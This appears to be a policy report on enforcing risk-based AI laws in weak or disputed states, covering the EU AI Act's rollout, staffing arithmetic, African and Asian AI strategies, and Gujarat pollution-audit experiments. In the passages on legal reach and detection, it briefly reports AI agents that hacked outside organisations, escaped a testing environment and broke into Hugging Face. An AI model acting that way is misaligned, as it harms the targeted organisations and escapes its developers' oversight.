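# Enforcing AI rules where state capacity is weak or authority is disputed

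## What it takes to enforce a rule on AI

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence sets stricter duties for AI systems that could do more harm, ranging from no duties to a ban. The best-known law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, whose levels run from "minimal" to "unacceptable" risk. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of five early sets of AI rules, found a similar graded design in a Brazilian bill and a stalled Canadian one. China and the United States instead wrote rules for particular technologies.

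Apart from bans, the strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. The law allows these systems only if their providers and deployers meet set duties. The provider is the company that builds the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work.

"Risk-based" also has an older meaning. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, use it for regulators who spend their limited staff and money where they judge the danger to be greatest. A law may grade its duties carefully by risk while the authority in charge has no plan for which firms to look at first.

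Whether a graded law changes anything depends largely on state capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. That ability rests on staff, money, information and authority. Early scholars of public administration assumed that officials would carry out whatever the legislature had decided. Najam (1995), in *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation*, describes how case studies published in the 1970s undermined that assumption by showing that ambitious American programmes of the 1960s had not gone to plan. He names administrative capacity as one of five factors that explain success or failure, alongside the content of the policy, the institutions it passes through, the commitment of the officials, and the groups that gain or lose by it. He also concludes that the explanations for rich and poor countries are much alike, although carrying out a policy is probably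 harder in poor ones. If he is right, enforcement in weak states does not need a separate theory.

### Making a rule and compelling someone to follow it

International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, the power to make a rule that covers someone, from jurisdiction to enforce, the power to compel that person to obey. Jurisdiction to enforce normally stops at the state's border.

The classic authority is the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, which sank, killing eight Turkish people. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France objected that Turkey could not try a French officer for something he did on a French ship unless it could point to a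 rule of international law allowing it.

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, rejected the French argument in 1927. It held that a state acting on its own territory has wide freedom to apply its laws to things that happened abroad, but that it needs a rule permitting it before it can use any kind of power on another state's soil.

The first half of that ruling has lost support. Serdy (2026) defends the judgment but admits that doing so feels almost socially unacceptable among international lawyers. He notes that states later acted to reverse the result for ship collisions, beginning with a 1952 convention. Van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues (2024), in *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace*, report that states no longer claim complete freedom to regulate foreigners abroad. States look for a link, such as a substantial effect at home, and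 other states object when the link is too thin. But the limit on enforcement still holds, they find, and a state needs another state's consent before it acts there.

Turkey could try Demons because the Lotus docked in Constantinople and he came ashore. But a company that sells software over the internet may never have a person, an office or a bank account in the country whose law it breaks.

### One credit-scoring tool, five steps

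*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) divides enforcement into five tasks: detecting bad conduct, developing tools to respond to it, using them, assessing whether they worked, and changing them if they did not. This list describes an agency that learns over years. For a single violation, it is more useful to divide enforcement into legal reach, detection, proof, order and compliance. All five must succeed before the rule changes what the firm does.

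Suppose a company in country A sells a credit-scoring tool over the internet to lenders in country B. The law in B treats credit scoring as high-risk and requires the provider to test the tool for discrimination and keep records of the tests. The company has done neither.

The law must first cover the company. If B's statute binds only firms registered in B, B cannot enforce it against a foreign company. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke (2026) published, covers providers who place a system on the EU market whether they are established in the Union or in a third country. The law must also cover the conduct, which can be less obvious. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. It is an open question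 whether the Act applies at all to a model that escapes its testing environment. This example assumes that B's law is well drafted and covers both the company and the missing tests.

To enforce a rule, an authority has to find out that it was broken. A borrower refused by an AI lending tool cannot see that it turns down applicants from her district twice as often as similar people elsewhere, and the lender may not know either. Even a well-resourced authority can miss much more conspicuous events. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

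Once B's regulator suspects a violation, it still has to prove it, and the company keeps both its test records and the tool in country A. The regulator can ask the company for the records or for access to run its own tests. It can also ask A's government through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state requests evidence or other help from another. A third option is to look for the pattern in the scores and loan decisions held by lenders in B, which requires no cross-border request but does require a competent statistician. Since August 2026 the EU has had the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models themselves. The unit that evaluates them had 36 staff just before that power took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

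Once a regulator has proof, an authority with the legal power to issue an order must issue one that survives an appeal. The EU has had gaps here too. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes a full year in which providers of new general-purpose models had duties but the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, had no power to enforce them. Many member states were also late in naming the national authorities that police most other AI systems. The deadline was August 2025, but *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found only eight of 27 countries on the Commission's list of national contact points the following March.

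The last step is compliance, when the company pays the fine, runs the tests or withdraws the tool. If it refuses but has money or an office in B, a court there can seize its assets. If it has neither, the *Lotus* rule prevents B from sending bailiffs to country A. B can hope that a court in A will help, or it can turn to people under its own authority. The lenders have their own duties as deployers, and B can order them to stop using the tool. B may also be able to command an intermediary, a company the service depends on, such as a bank, a telecom operator or a cloud host.

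### Why the steps multiply

A case must succeed at all five steps, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky popularised this reasoning in *Implementation* (1973), which applied it to the many approvals that American federal programmes needed.

Suppose, for example, that each of the five enforcement steps succeeds in 60% of the cases that reach it. Out of 1,000 violations, the law covers 600. The regulator hears of 360, proves 216 and issues orders in about 130. The company complies in about 78, so the overall success rate is roughly 8%, even though each step works more often than not.

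| Invented case | Overall success |
|---|---|
| All five steps at 60% | 7.8% |
| One step raised to 90% | 11.7% |
| One step raised to 100% | 13.0% |
| Two steps raised to 90% | 17.5% |
| All five steps raised to 80% | 32.8% |
| All five steps raised to 90% | 59.0% |

Fixing only one step of enforcement has a limited effect. A government that hires enough inspectors to catch every violation but changes nothing else goes from 8% to 13%.

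The remedy changes when one step is much worse than the others. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time and compliance is 10%, the overall rate is 6.6%, close to the first case. Perfect detection would raise it only to 7.3%, while raising compliance to 60% would raise it to 39%. So two countries with similarly low overall rates may need quite different repairs, and the overall rate alone isn't enough to tell which. A donor who paid for inspectors to improve detection in the second country would mostly waste the money.

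*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander 1989) re-examined the original model and found that its pessimistic result depended on its assumptions, that its probabilities had no empirical basis, and that it fitted only one special kind of process. The 60% used above is likewise not an estimate for any country. The steps are also correlated, which measuring each one separately would not show. A company with a local office is easier to investigate and easier to fine, so cases that pass one step tend to pass the next. If a country scored 60% on every step measured separately, and the same cases passed each time, its overall rate would be 60%.

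Bowen's *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) gives another reason for hope, which is that officials can retry a failed step. If the regulator in the 60% case retries each failed step once, with the same odds, each step succeeds 84% of the time and the whole chain 42% of the time, more than five times as often as before. Bowen also recommends packaging, which means getting several approvals at once. A settlement in which the company admits the breach and agrees to fix it would combine proof, order and compliance into one step. If that step also worked 60% of the time, the whole chain would succeed about 22% of the time without retries. Both tactics need staff who can stay with a case, and weak regulators are short of such staff.

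### When a firm obeys

Few rules depend on catching every violator. They work mainly because firms expect trouble if they break them. In its simplest form the condition is that a firm complies when

P × F > S

where P is the chance that the state actually makes it pay, F is the penalty and S is what the firm saves by breaking the rule. P is the product of the five steps.

If skipping the discrimination tests saves the credit-scoring company €1 million, a fine would have to exceed about €12.9 million to deter it when the chance of being fined is 7.8%, but only about €2.4 million when the chance is 42%. Large fines are therefore tempting for a weak state, since raising the maximum fine in a statute costs almost nothing. According to Gao, the AI Act's maximum fine for breaching its transparency duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

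But P and F are not independent. The larger the fine, the harder the firm will fight it, and a foreign firm can leave. The most a state can extract from such a firm is roughly what the firm would lose by leaving, which is its local assets plus the profits it still expects to make there. That may be billions in a large market, but in a small, poor one it may be less than the cost of complying, in which case no fine set in law will satisfy the condition.

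Firms also respond to more than money, and Baldwin and Black want regulators to consider how firms differ in attitude and outlook. Detection alone can damage a firm's reputation, since customers may leave if a newspaper publishes the pattern of refusals, even before a regulator has written an order. Firms also have reason to comply when buyers or a larger regulator make compliance a condition of market access. Habit helps too, since a provider that already keeps test records for one strict market may find it simpler to keep them everywhere.

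It is hard to tell from the AI record so far how strong these motives are. Over 180 organisations signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They may have signed out of concern for their reputations, but a purely self-interested firm would have signed too, because the duties behind the code are binding and signing gives a firm a documented way to show that it meets them. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that developers who find one country's safety rules too burdensome may instead move their work to a country with laxer ones.

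### Three conditions that damage the chain

Weak state capacity is the most obvious obstacle to enforcement. It mainly hampers detection and proof, though a shortage of lawyers will also lead to flawed orders. A regulator with five inspectors and no statistician, for instance, would probably never learn about a credit-scoring tool that broke the rules, and could not prove its case if it did.

Authority is divided when a central and a regional government both claim the power to regulate the same conduct. In a federation, a national ministry and a state prosecutor might each open a case against the tool, and the company could then argue in court that the wrong one had issued the order. Much of the argument would be about preemption, in which national law displaces regional law. Divided authority weakens legal reach and order the most, but it can also weaken detection if each government leaves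 that work to the other.

Sovereignty is contested when the government that controls a territory is not the one most states recognise there, or when two governments claim it. Somaliland has run its own police and courts since the 1990s, though most states regard it as part of Somalia. A de facto authority, the body that actually governs such a place, may be able to inspect a local lender but have difficulty when it needs something from abroad. Foreign courts may not recognise its statutes or orders, and foreign ministries may not answer its requests for evidence. This weakens legal reach, proof and compliance, and hiring more staff will not fix it.

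### Why older laws supply the evidence

AI laws themselves have hardly any enforcement record to test this against. The EU is furthest ahead with a law of this type, but it has had the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only since August 2026. Its first such investigation was reported in October. Its main rules for high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring tools, do not apply until December 2027, and its rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products do not apply until August 2028.

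Data protection, telecoms and cybercrime laws have track records going back decades, often in the same states that are now considering AI laws. Data protection is the closest comparison, because it also requires a small public authority to regulate foreign companies that serve local people from a distance. Van Benthem and colleagues consider the EU's General Data Protection Regulation a success because it protects EU residents against any entity that processes their data, wherever that entity is. But this is mainly a claim about legal reach, and it leaves open how many foreign companies have paid fines. Telecoms law shows what a state can do without a foreign firm's cooperation when it controls the licences and the networks. Cybercrime law shows how states fare when the offender is abroad and the police there will not pursue him.

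The comparisons with cybercrime and data protection are misleading in places. Cybercrime probably makes detection and proof look harder than they will be for ordinary AI companies, because cybercriminals hide while AI providers advertise. Data protection may make them look easier, because stolen personal data tends to turn up for sale, which reveals the breach. An untested credit-scoring tool can keep producing scores without drawing attention.

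## The work a risk-based AI law gives its regulator

A government that adopts an AI law modelled on the EU's has to decide which systems count as high-risk, approve the bodies that assess them, read providers' documentation, check products already on the market, handle incident reports and impose fines. Each of these six jobs needs different staff. The statute establishes legal reach, but detecting violations, proving them and issuing orders depend on this work.

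### Six jobs in one office

The AI Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The newest ban, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, exam scoring and remote biometric identification.

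Providers classify their own products first. A company whose tool falls in a listed field can decide that the tool poses no significant risk and write down its reasons, so the regulator has to find and reverse the wrong decisions. A program that puts CVs into a common format is a clerical aid, and one that ranks the applicants is high-risk, but a single product may do either depending on a setting. Determining which it does takes a lawyer who knows hiring and is willing to examine the software.

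The second job belongs to a "notifying authority". Marcelin explains that it designates independent organisations to test AI systems and tells the Commission and the other member states which ones it has chosen. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a guide to the Act, notes that outside assessment covers only some biometric systems, plus products such as medical devices whose safety law already requires it. The credit-scoring company from the earlier example would assess itself. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, expects existing assessors of machinery and radio equipment to extend their work to AI. That is sensible where such assessors exist, but a country without testing laboratories lacks assessors who could do this. Every country also needs someone to supervise the assessors, because the AI providers they assess pay them.

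The technical demands rise sharply when an authority reviews documentation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the rule that authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its provider used for training and testing. They can see the source code only when they need it to judge compliance and the other material has proved insufficient. For the credit-scoring tool, the test file would contain approval rates for different groups, and an official would need statistical expertise to work out whether the people in the test sample resemble the country's actual borrowers. From December 2027, certain deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and notify the authority of the results, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

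Checks on products already in use look more like ordinary product inspection, and authorities can carry them out remotely, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* summary. An inspector who tests one toaster learns about others from the same factory, but a lending tool behaves differently with each lender's data and settings. It may also change with the next update, so a pass may mean little a few months later. Inspectors need access to the running system as well as its documentation, and the technical skill to test it.

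Providers must also report serious incidents to the regulator, normally within 15 days. The regulator cannot control how many reports arrive, but it has to sort them quickly and work out whether the fault lay in the model, the customer's data or the person using the system.

A regulator needs litigators to impose fines, because any procedural mistake could be grounds for appeal. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, even a request to the maker of a general-purpose model for documents must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers.

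Article 70 of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman quotes, requires authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and existing standards. Hardly anyone knows all seven fields, so an authority that took the article literally would need a team of specialists before handling its first case.

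### A year's workload, with invented numbers

Suppose a country has 2,000 high-risk systems in use, and each officer has 1,200 hours a year for casework after leave, training and meetings. These figures are invented.

| Job | Cases a year | Hours per case | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed classifications | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Audits of assessors | 5 | 120 | 600 |
| Documentation reviews | 200 | 40 | 8,000 |
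| Tests of products in use | 40 | 200 | 8,000 |
| Incident reports | 150 | 16 | 2,400 |
| Penalty cases | 10 | 400 | 4,000 |
| All jobs | | | 24,000 |

This is work for 20 officers. Even they would read each system's file only once in ten years and test it once in fifty.

An authority with five officers has 6,000 working hours a year. Resolving disputed classifications, supervising assessors and handling incident reports take 4,000 of those hours, and the authority cannot control when this work arrives. If the officers spend the remaining 2,000 hours reviewing documentation at 40 hours a file, they can read 50 files a year. Reading all 2,000 files would take them 40 years, and they would have no time to test systems or impose fines.

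Doubling the staff to ten would quadruple the free hours, from 2,000 to 8,000. The first few posts in a new authority therefore add hardly any inspection, and a donor who judged the project by its early results might stop funding it just before inspections began to increase.

The hours per file are the least certain numbers here. Officers might cut the 40 hours a great deal by having an AI model do the first reading, but one of them would still have to defend the finding in court.

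### How the EU has fared

The EU has more money and regulatory experience than most of the governments that borrow from its law, yet it has still missed deadlines. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming a market surveillance authority, which polices products in use, and a notifying authority. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most of them behind schedule one week before the deadline. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's tracker, nine states had named both authorities, 12 had named one or had a bill or an announcement pending, and six had named neither.

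Wealth does not explain which countries finished. The nine that did included Cyprus, Malta, Lithuania and Slovenia. Germany and France were still waiting for legislation, and Austria, Belgium and Estonia were among the six.

Other counts differ widely because they use different criteria. The eight states that Marcelin found in March were those with a contact point on the Commission's list. By contrast, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, reports that every member state had notified its authorities. CMS counted all the inspectorates that already police some kind of product, since the Act leaves AI inside a product largely to whoever polices that product. Greece's recycling agency, for example, is one of CMS's 2,000, while the tracker puts Greece among the six states that have appointed nobody.

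All 27 states had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, and CMS counted 208 of them. This was easier because many of them, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities, already existed and governments only had to list them. CMS doubts that most of the 2,000 authorities it counts could understand an AI system's source code, although all of them can ask for it.

None of these counts measures staff or money, but the Act requires member states to report on both. Under the European Commission's *Article 70*, they had to report on their authorities' finances and personnel, and assess whether these were adequate, by August 2025. They must do so again every two years.

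The Commission kept the job of policing general-purpose models, and it has moved faster there. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and refusing an information request is itself an offence (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them, and the makers of models that pose systemic risks got extra questions (GRIP, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). In September a Commission spokesman said publicly that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this a new step because the remark came in response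 to actual incidents.

Staffing is the weak point. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July and that the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 in late September. If these are the same unit, it has little more than one person for each company that received a request. With so few people, it is much easier to ask questions than to check the answers. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, according to newsletter #115. In an open letter to EU leaders, described in the same issue, the signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

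The high-risk rules were also due to start in August 2026. On 29 June, about five weeks before that date, the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, gave final approval to a delay, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services. The new date for AI inside regulated products is August 2028.

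The delay gives the late states another 16 months to prepare for stand-alone systems. But because the EU has not yet applied the high-risk rules, it cannot tell governments copying them how many hours a file takes.

### Plans and budgets in poorer states

*Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026), by two former civil servants in Bangladesh, examines that country's new AI policy. The policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with powers like a court's. Income per head in Bangladesh is about US$2,800, and the main government databases cannot exchange data. New government bodies start with officials on loan from other ministries. Chowdhury and Das expect the new National Data Governance Authority to open with about a dozen people, most of whom have no background in machine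 learning.

Splitting the work among seven bodies makes the staffing problem worse. If each needs only a director and a lawyer before it can handle a case, the first 14 people hired will not be inspectors. The EU divides the work among far more authorities, but most of them already had offices, budgets and inspectors.

Rwanda's government approved an AI policy in April 2023 and estimated that it would cost US$76.5 million over five years. It raised US$1.2 million that year, less than 2% of the total. That figure excludes any money raised since, but the Responsible AI Office, which was to carry out the policy, had still not opened when Chowdhury and Das published their article in April 2026.

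Kenya's government estimated that its AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 would cost 152 billion shillings, or about 30 billion a year. Kimumwe, writing for CIPESA, an African digital-rights organisation, found no dedicated money for it in the 2026/27 budget. The whole allocation for information and communications technology was 8.6 billion shillings, less than a third of the strategy's yearly cost, and most of it was for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online. Kimumwe also finds that most African governments with AI plans, unlike Kenya's, have not published a cost estimate.

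He also objects to the way governments divide the work. In Rwanda, the technology ministry's AI office is to lead, the utilities regulator writes ethical guidelines, and the cybersecurity authority watches over data protection. Ethiopia splits its policy among an AI institute, a ministry and several sector agencies. Each body has a reason to leave a difficult case to another.

Ghana published a national AI strategy in 2023 that provided for a Responsible AI Office, but that office did not exist by April 2026 either. The comparison with EU states needs some care, because Chowdhury and Das's article refers to laws in its title, while its main cases are policies and strategies. A strategy does not bind a credit-scoring company, so an inspector has nothing to enforce yet.

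Nigeria is closer to binding rules. *Risk Classification, Regulatory Sovereignty, and Africa's Decisive Window in Global AI Governance* (Evans, 2026) calls the country's emerging licensing regime for high-risk AI the most advanced statutory response in Africa. The paper counts only 16 of 54 African states with even a national strategy by mid-2026. Under the EU's system the authority can choose which files to read, but a licensing authority has to answer every applicant. In the invented country above, reading all 2,000 files would take 80,000 hours and require 67 officers. A small licensing office would therefore either delay systems' entry to the market or approve applications without reading them.

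Peru, Kazakhstan and Vietnam have gone further and brought risk-based AI rules into force, all in the first months of 2026. Their regulators have had less than a year to act, and Vietnam's law as passed let systems already in use delay compliance until 2027. That record is too short to judge any of them fairly, and a first fine or two would prove little.

### Copying the form without the function

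The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term isomorphic mimicry to explain why some offices exist mainly on paper, most fully in their book *Building State Capability* (2017). Just as some harmless snakes avoid predators because they have the bright bands of a venomous species, a government can protect itself by having the modern statute, agency and strategy that capable governments have. Lenders, donors and investors can easily see these things from abroad, but finding out whether the agency's inspectors ever visit anyone takes time and local knowledge. So officials win money and approval for putting these things in place, and an agency that achieves nothing can survive for years. One of Andrews's examples is Uganda, whose anti-corruption laws earned nearly full marks from the monitoring group Global Integrity while its practice scored far lower.

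Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also warn against "premature load bearing", which means giving a weak organisation more work than it can handle. The five-officer authority above is an example. If the law required those officers to review all 2,000 files, they would start approving them with little scrutiny. Companies would learn that a thick file is enough, and the habit might well outlast the staff shortage that caused it. On this view, an over-ambitious law is worse than no law, because it damages the office that would have to enforce a better one later.

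Parts of the AI record fit this account. Kimumwe describes a tendency to replicate models from the global North with little real domestic consultation. Chowdhury and Das report that Germany's development agency and UNESCO worked with Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh on their policies, so officials plausibly had outside approval in mind. International comparisons could strengthen the incentive to seek that approval. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) score the AI policies of eight jurisdictions, but state that they assess documents and do not estimate enforcement success. A ranking that ignored this distinction would reward Bangladesh for announcing seven bodies.

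But an office that has not opened may just be late. Ghana's cabinet approved the strategy only in February 2026, two months before Chowdhury and Das noted the missing office. Belgium and Estonia had not named their AI authorities by June either, and few people would conclude from this that those two states merely imitate government. Delay is a less convincing explanation for Indonesia, whose 2020 strategy provided for an AI ethics council that still did not exist more than five years later.

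Budgets probably distinguish the two explanations better than dates do, because a government that is merely slow will usually have set money aside, while one that wanted the announcement has little reason to. By that test, Kenya's strategy looks worse than Ghana's late office, though one year's budget is weak evidence.

### Whether a law can come before the capacity

Defenders of early legislation reply that a statute helps a state build capacity. Without one, a ministry has trouble justifying new posts, citizens have no legal duty to hold it to, and companies have no date to prepare for. Evans adds that African states that wait will import the compliance costs of other countries' rules and lose regulatory sovereignty for a generation. That is a reason to want effective rules early, but a law that nobody enforces would not help much, since companies would go on designing their products to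 meet EU rules.

The EU's AI Office is the best recent evidence for the reply, because its rules came first and enforcement followed. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, recalls very cooperative supervision during the year when providers had duties but faced no penalties. The first formal requests went out only three weeks after the office's powers began. But the office belongs to the Commission, had a budget from the start, and employs around 140 people by Chowdhury and Das's count. A weak state can delay penalties for a year more easily than it can hire a staff that size.

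African data protection is a closer parallel. Kimumwe counts 40 countries on the continent with data protection laws, and several of their authorities began with a statute and a handful of staff and now fine companies. But he also finds that many such regulators answer to political appointees and lack a clear source of funding despite having a statute.

Outside pressure also seems to matter. EU states that lag behind face a published list, a report on their resources every two years and a Commission that can take them to court. Bangladesh has no equivalent above it. Its parliament could create a weaker version by requiring the regulator to publish each year how many officers it employs and how many files they read, which would at least make the regulator's actual work as visible as its formal structure.

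Chowdhury and Das do not want poorer countries to wait either. They recommend one well-funded regulator instead of several, government databases that can exchange data, training for officials before agencies deploy AI, and a focus on two or three sectors. In the invented workload, if lending and hiring account for 300 of the 2,000 systems, the five officers could use their spare hours to read each file in those two sectors once every six years instead of once every 40. They would also have fewer incident reports and disputes to handle, which might leave time to impose an occasional fine.

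## Finding violations with few inspectors

The five-officer authority described above can read 50 of its 2,000 files a year. If one system in ten breaks the rules and the officers pick files at random, they will find about five of the 200 violators. Anything else they learn has to come from other people, who have their own reasons to speak up or keep quiet.

### What it costs to learn of a breach

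Inspection takes the most staff time. In the invented workload, an officer needs 40 hours to read a file and 200 to test a product. But if the visit is a surprise, the company has less chance to select the evidence the officer sees.

A law can shift most of the cost of inspection to companies by making them hire auditors, so that the regulator only has to read the reports. Self-reporting costs the regulator even less. Under the EU's incident rule, the provider investigates and writes up the case, and an officer might spend two days processing it. But companies report only what they have noticed and are willing to admit, and they have little reason to admit a violation unless they think the regulator could find out some other way. Self-reporting therefore works badly as the only way to find violations.

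Complaints are free to collect, but the victim has to notice the harm, and a borrower refused by the credit-scoring tool usually can't. An office that must answer every complaint may also spend its year on people who know how to write to a regulator.

The last source is outside testing, in which journalists, academics or campaigners use a service as a customer would and publish what they find. The testers pay for the testing and choose what to test.

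AI regulators have too little experience to know which of these works best. Better evidence comes from the regulation of factory pollution in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Economists ran three randomised experiments there with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which is responsible for about 20,000 plants.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, because inspections by the state pollution board seemed to have failed. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution and sends a report to the board. The safeguards are strict on paper. The board recertifies auditors every two years and can strike off any who file false reports, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

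Plants, auditors and officials all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Auditing a textile plant properly cost about 40,000 rupees (US$800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

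- They assigned the auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- They sent engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the better half 52,500.

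The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges re-measured a sample of these plants too. Auditors had reported that 93% of the sample met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

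Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because of cleaner water. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrank the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst ones and many remained over the limit.

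Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the board punishes. Plants less than 50% over a limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore threatened only the worst polluters. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the sample, so plants had good reason to believe a bad report would hurt them. An AI authority that has never fined anyone could improve its audits just as much and see no change in companies' behaviour.

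The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They think the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or hand some of it back to the client. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win business. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. This evidence is weaker, though, because every auditor in the reformed group became eligible at once.

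The study estimated that the reform cost about US$1,300 per plant and, tentatively, that its benefits were US$7,300. The study also raised the money for the central pool, so the experiment does not show whether a poor state would keep paying. Making auditors more reliable does not address companies that never hire one. Around 30% of plants in each group filed no audit, and under the old system the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely to skip it.

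### Why a few re-checks can be enough

A re-check costs about as much as an audit, so a regulator that repeated all of them would save nothing. It can repeat only a few because auditors have many clients and one lie can cost them all of them. An audit team in Gujarat may handle up to 15 plants a year. If each audit has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, a team that lies in all 15 will face at least one with probability

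1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%

Re-checking the same 20% of assessments works much less well in a small market. An AI assessor who handles three products a year and lies about all of them would have only a 49% chance of being re-checked. To get back to 96%, the regulator would have to repeat about two-thirds of the assessments. Small countries will therefore get less from each re-check unless they pool their assessors with neighbours.

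### More inspections or better-aimed ones

During the audit experiment, the same team tested the most obvious remedy for weak detection, more frequent inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance in that group rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra inspectors were visiting the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, half of them received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers built a model of the board's choices, using the experiment to estimate its key parameters. In their simulations, inspections targeted by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio depends on the model,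 but the experiment measured the weak effect of the random inspections directly.

This suggests that the five-officer authority should draw up a shortlist. Suppose complaints, press reports and knowledge of the sector produce a list of 100 systems, 40 of which break the rules. If the officers read 50 files from that list, they will find about 20 violators instead of five.

Targeting has two drawbacks. Companies that know they are not on the list need not fear an inspection, and officers who choose whom to visit can take bribes. The Gujarat board seems to have used its discretion well on the whole, but an office under political pressure might spare companies with ties to the minister. Reading 40 files from the list and ten at random would still find about 17 violators, and it would keep every company at some risk of inspection. The random files would also show how well the list identifies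 violators, which matters for a new authority with no past inspections to learn from. Even after decades of inspections, the Gujarat board had poor information about how much individual plants polluted, and the researchers found that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

### Meters in Surat

The third experiment supplied better information. Gujarat launched the world's first market for particulate emissions in Surat and randomly assigned plants to it (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, 2025). The sample was 317 large coal-burning plants (The Week, *India's first pollution market cuts emissions*, 2025). The board capped total emissions from the plants in the market and issued permits for that amount. Plants that could cut pollution cheaply sold their spare permits to plants that could not.

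In a market like this, a plant must hold a permit for every kilogram it emits, so its emissions have to be measured all the time. An auditor's three visits a year would not be enough. Instead, meters in the plants' chimneys measured particles continuously, which left no auditor for the plants to choose or pay.

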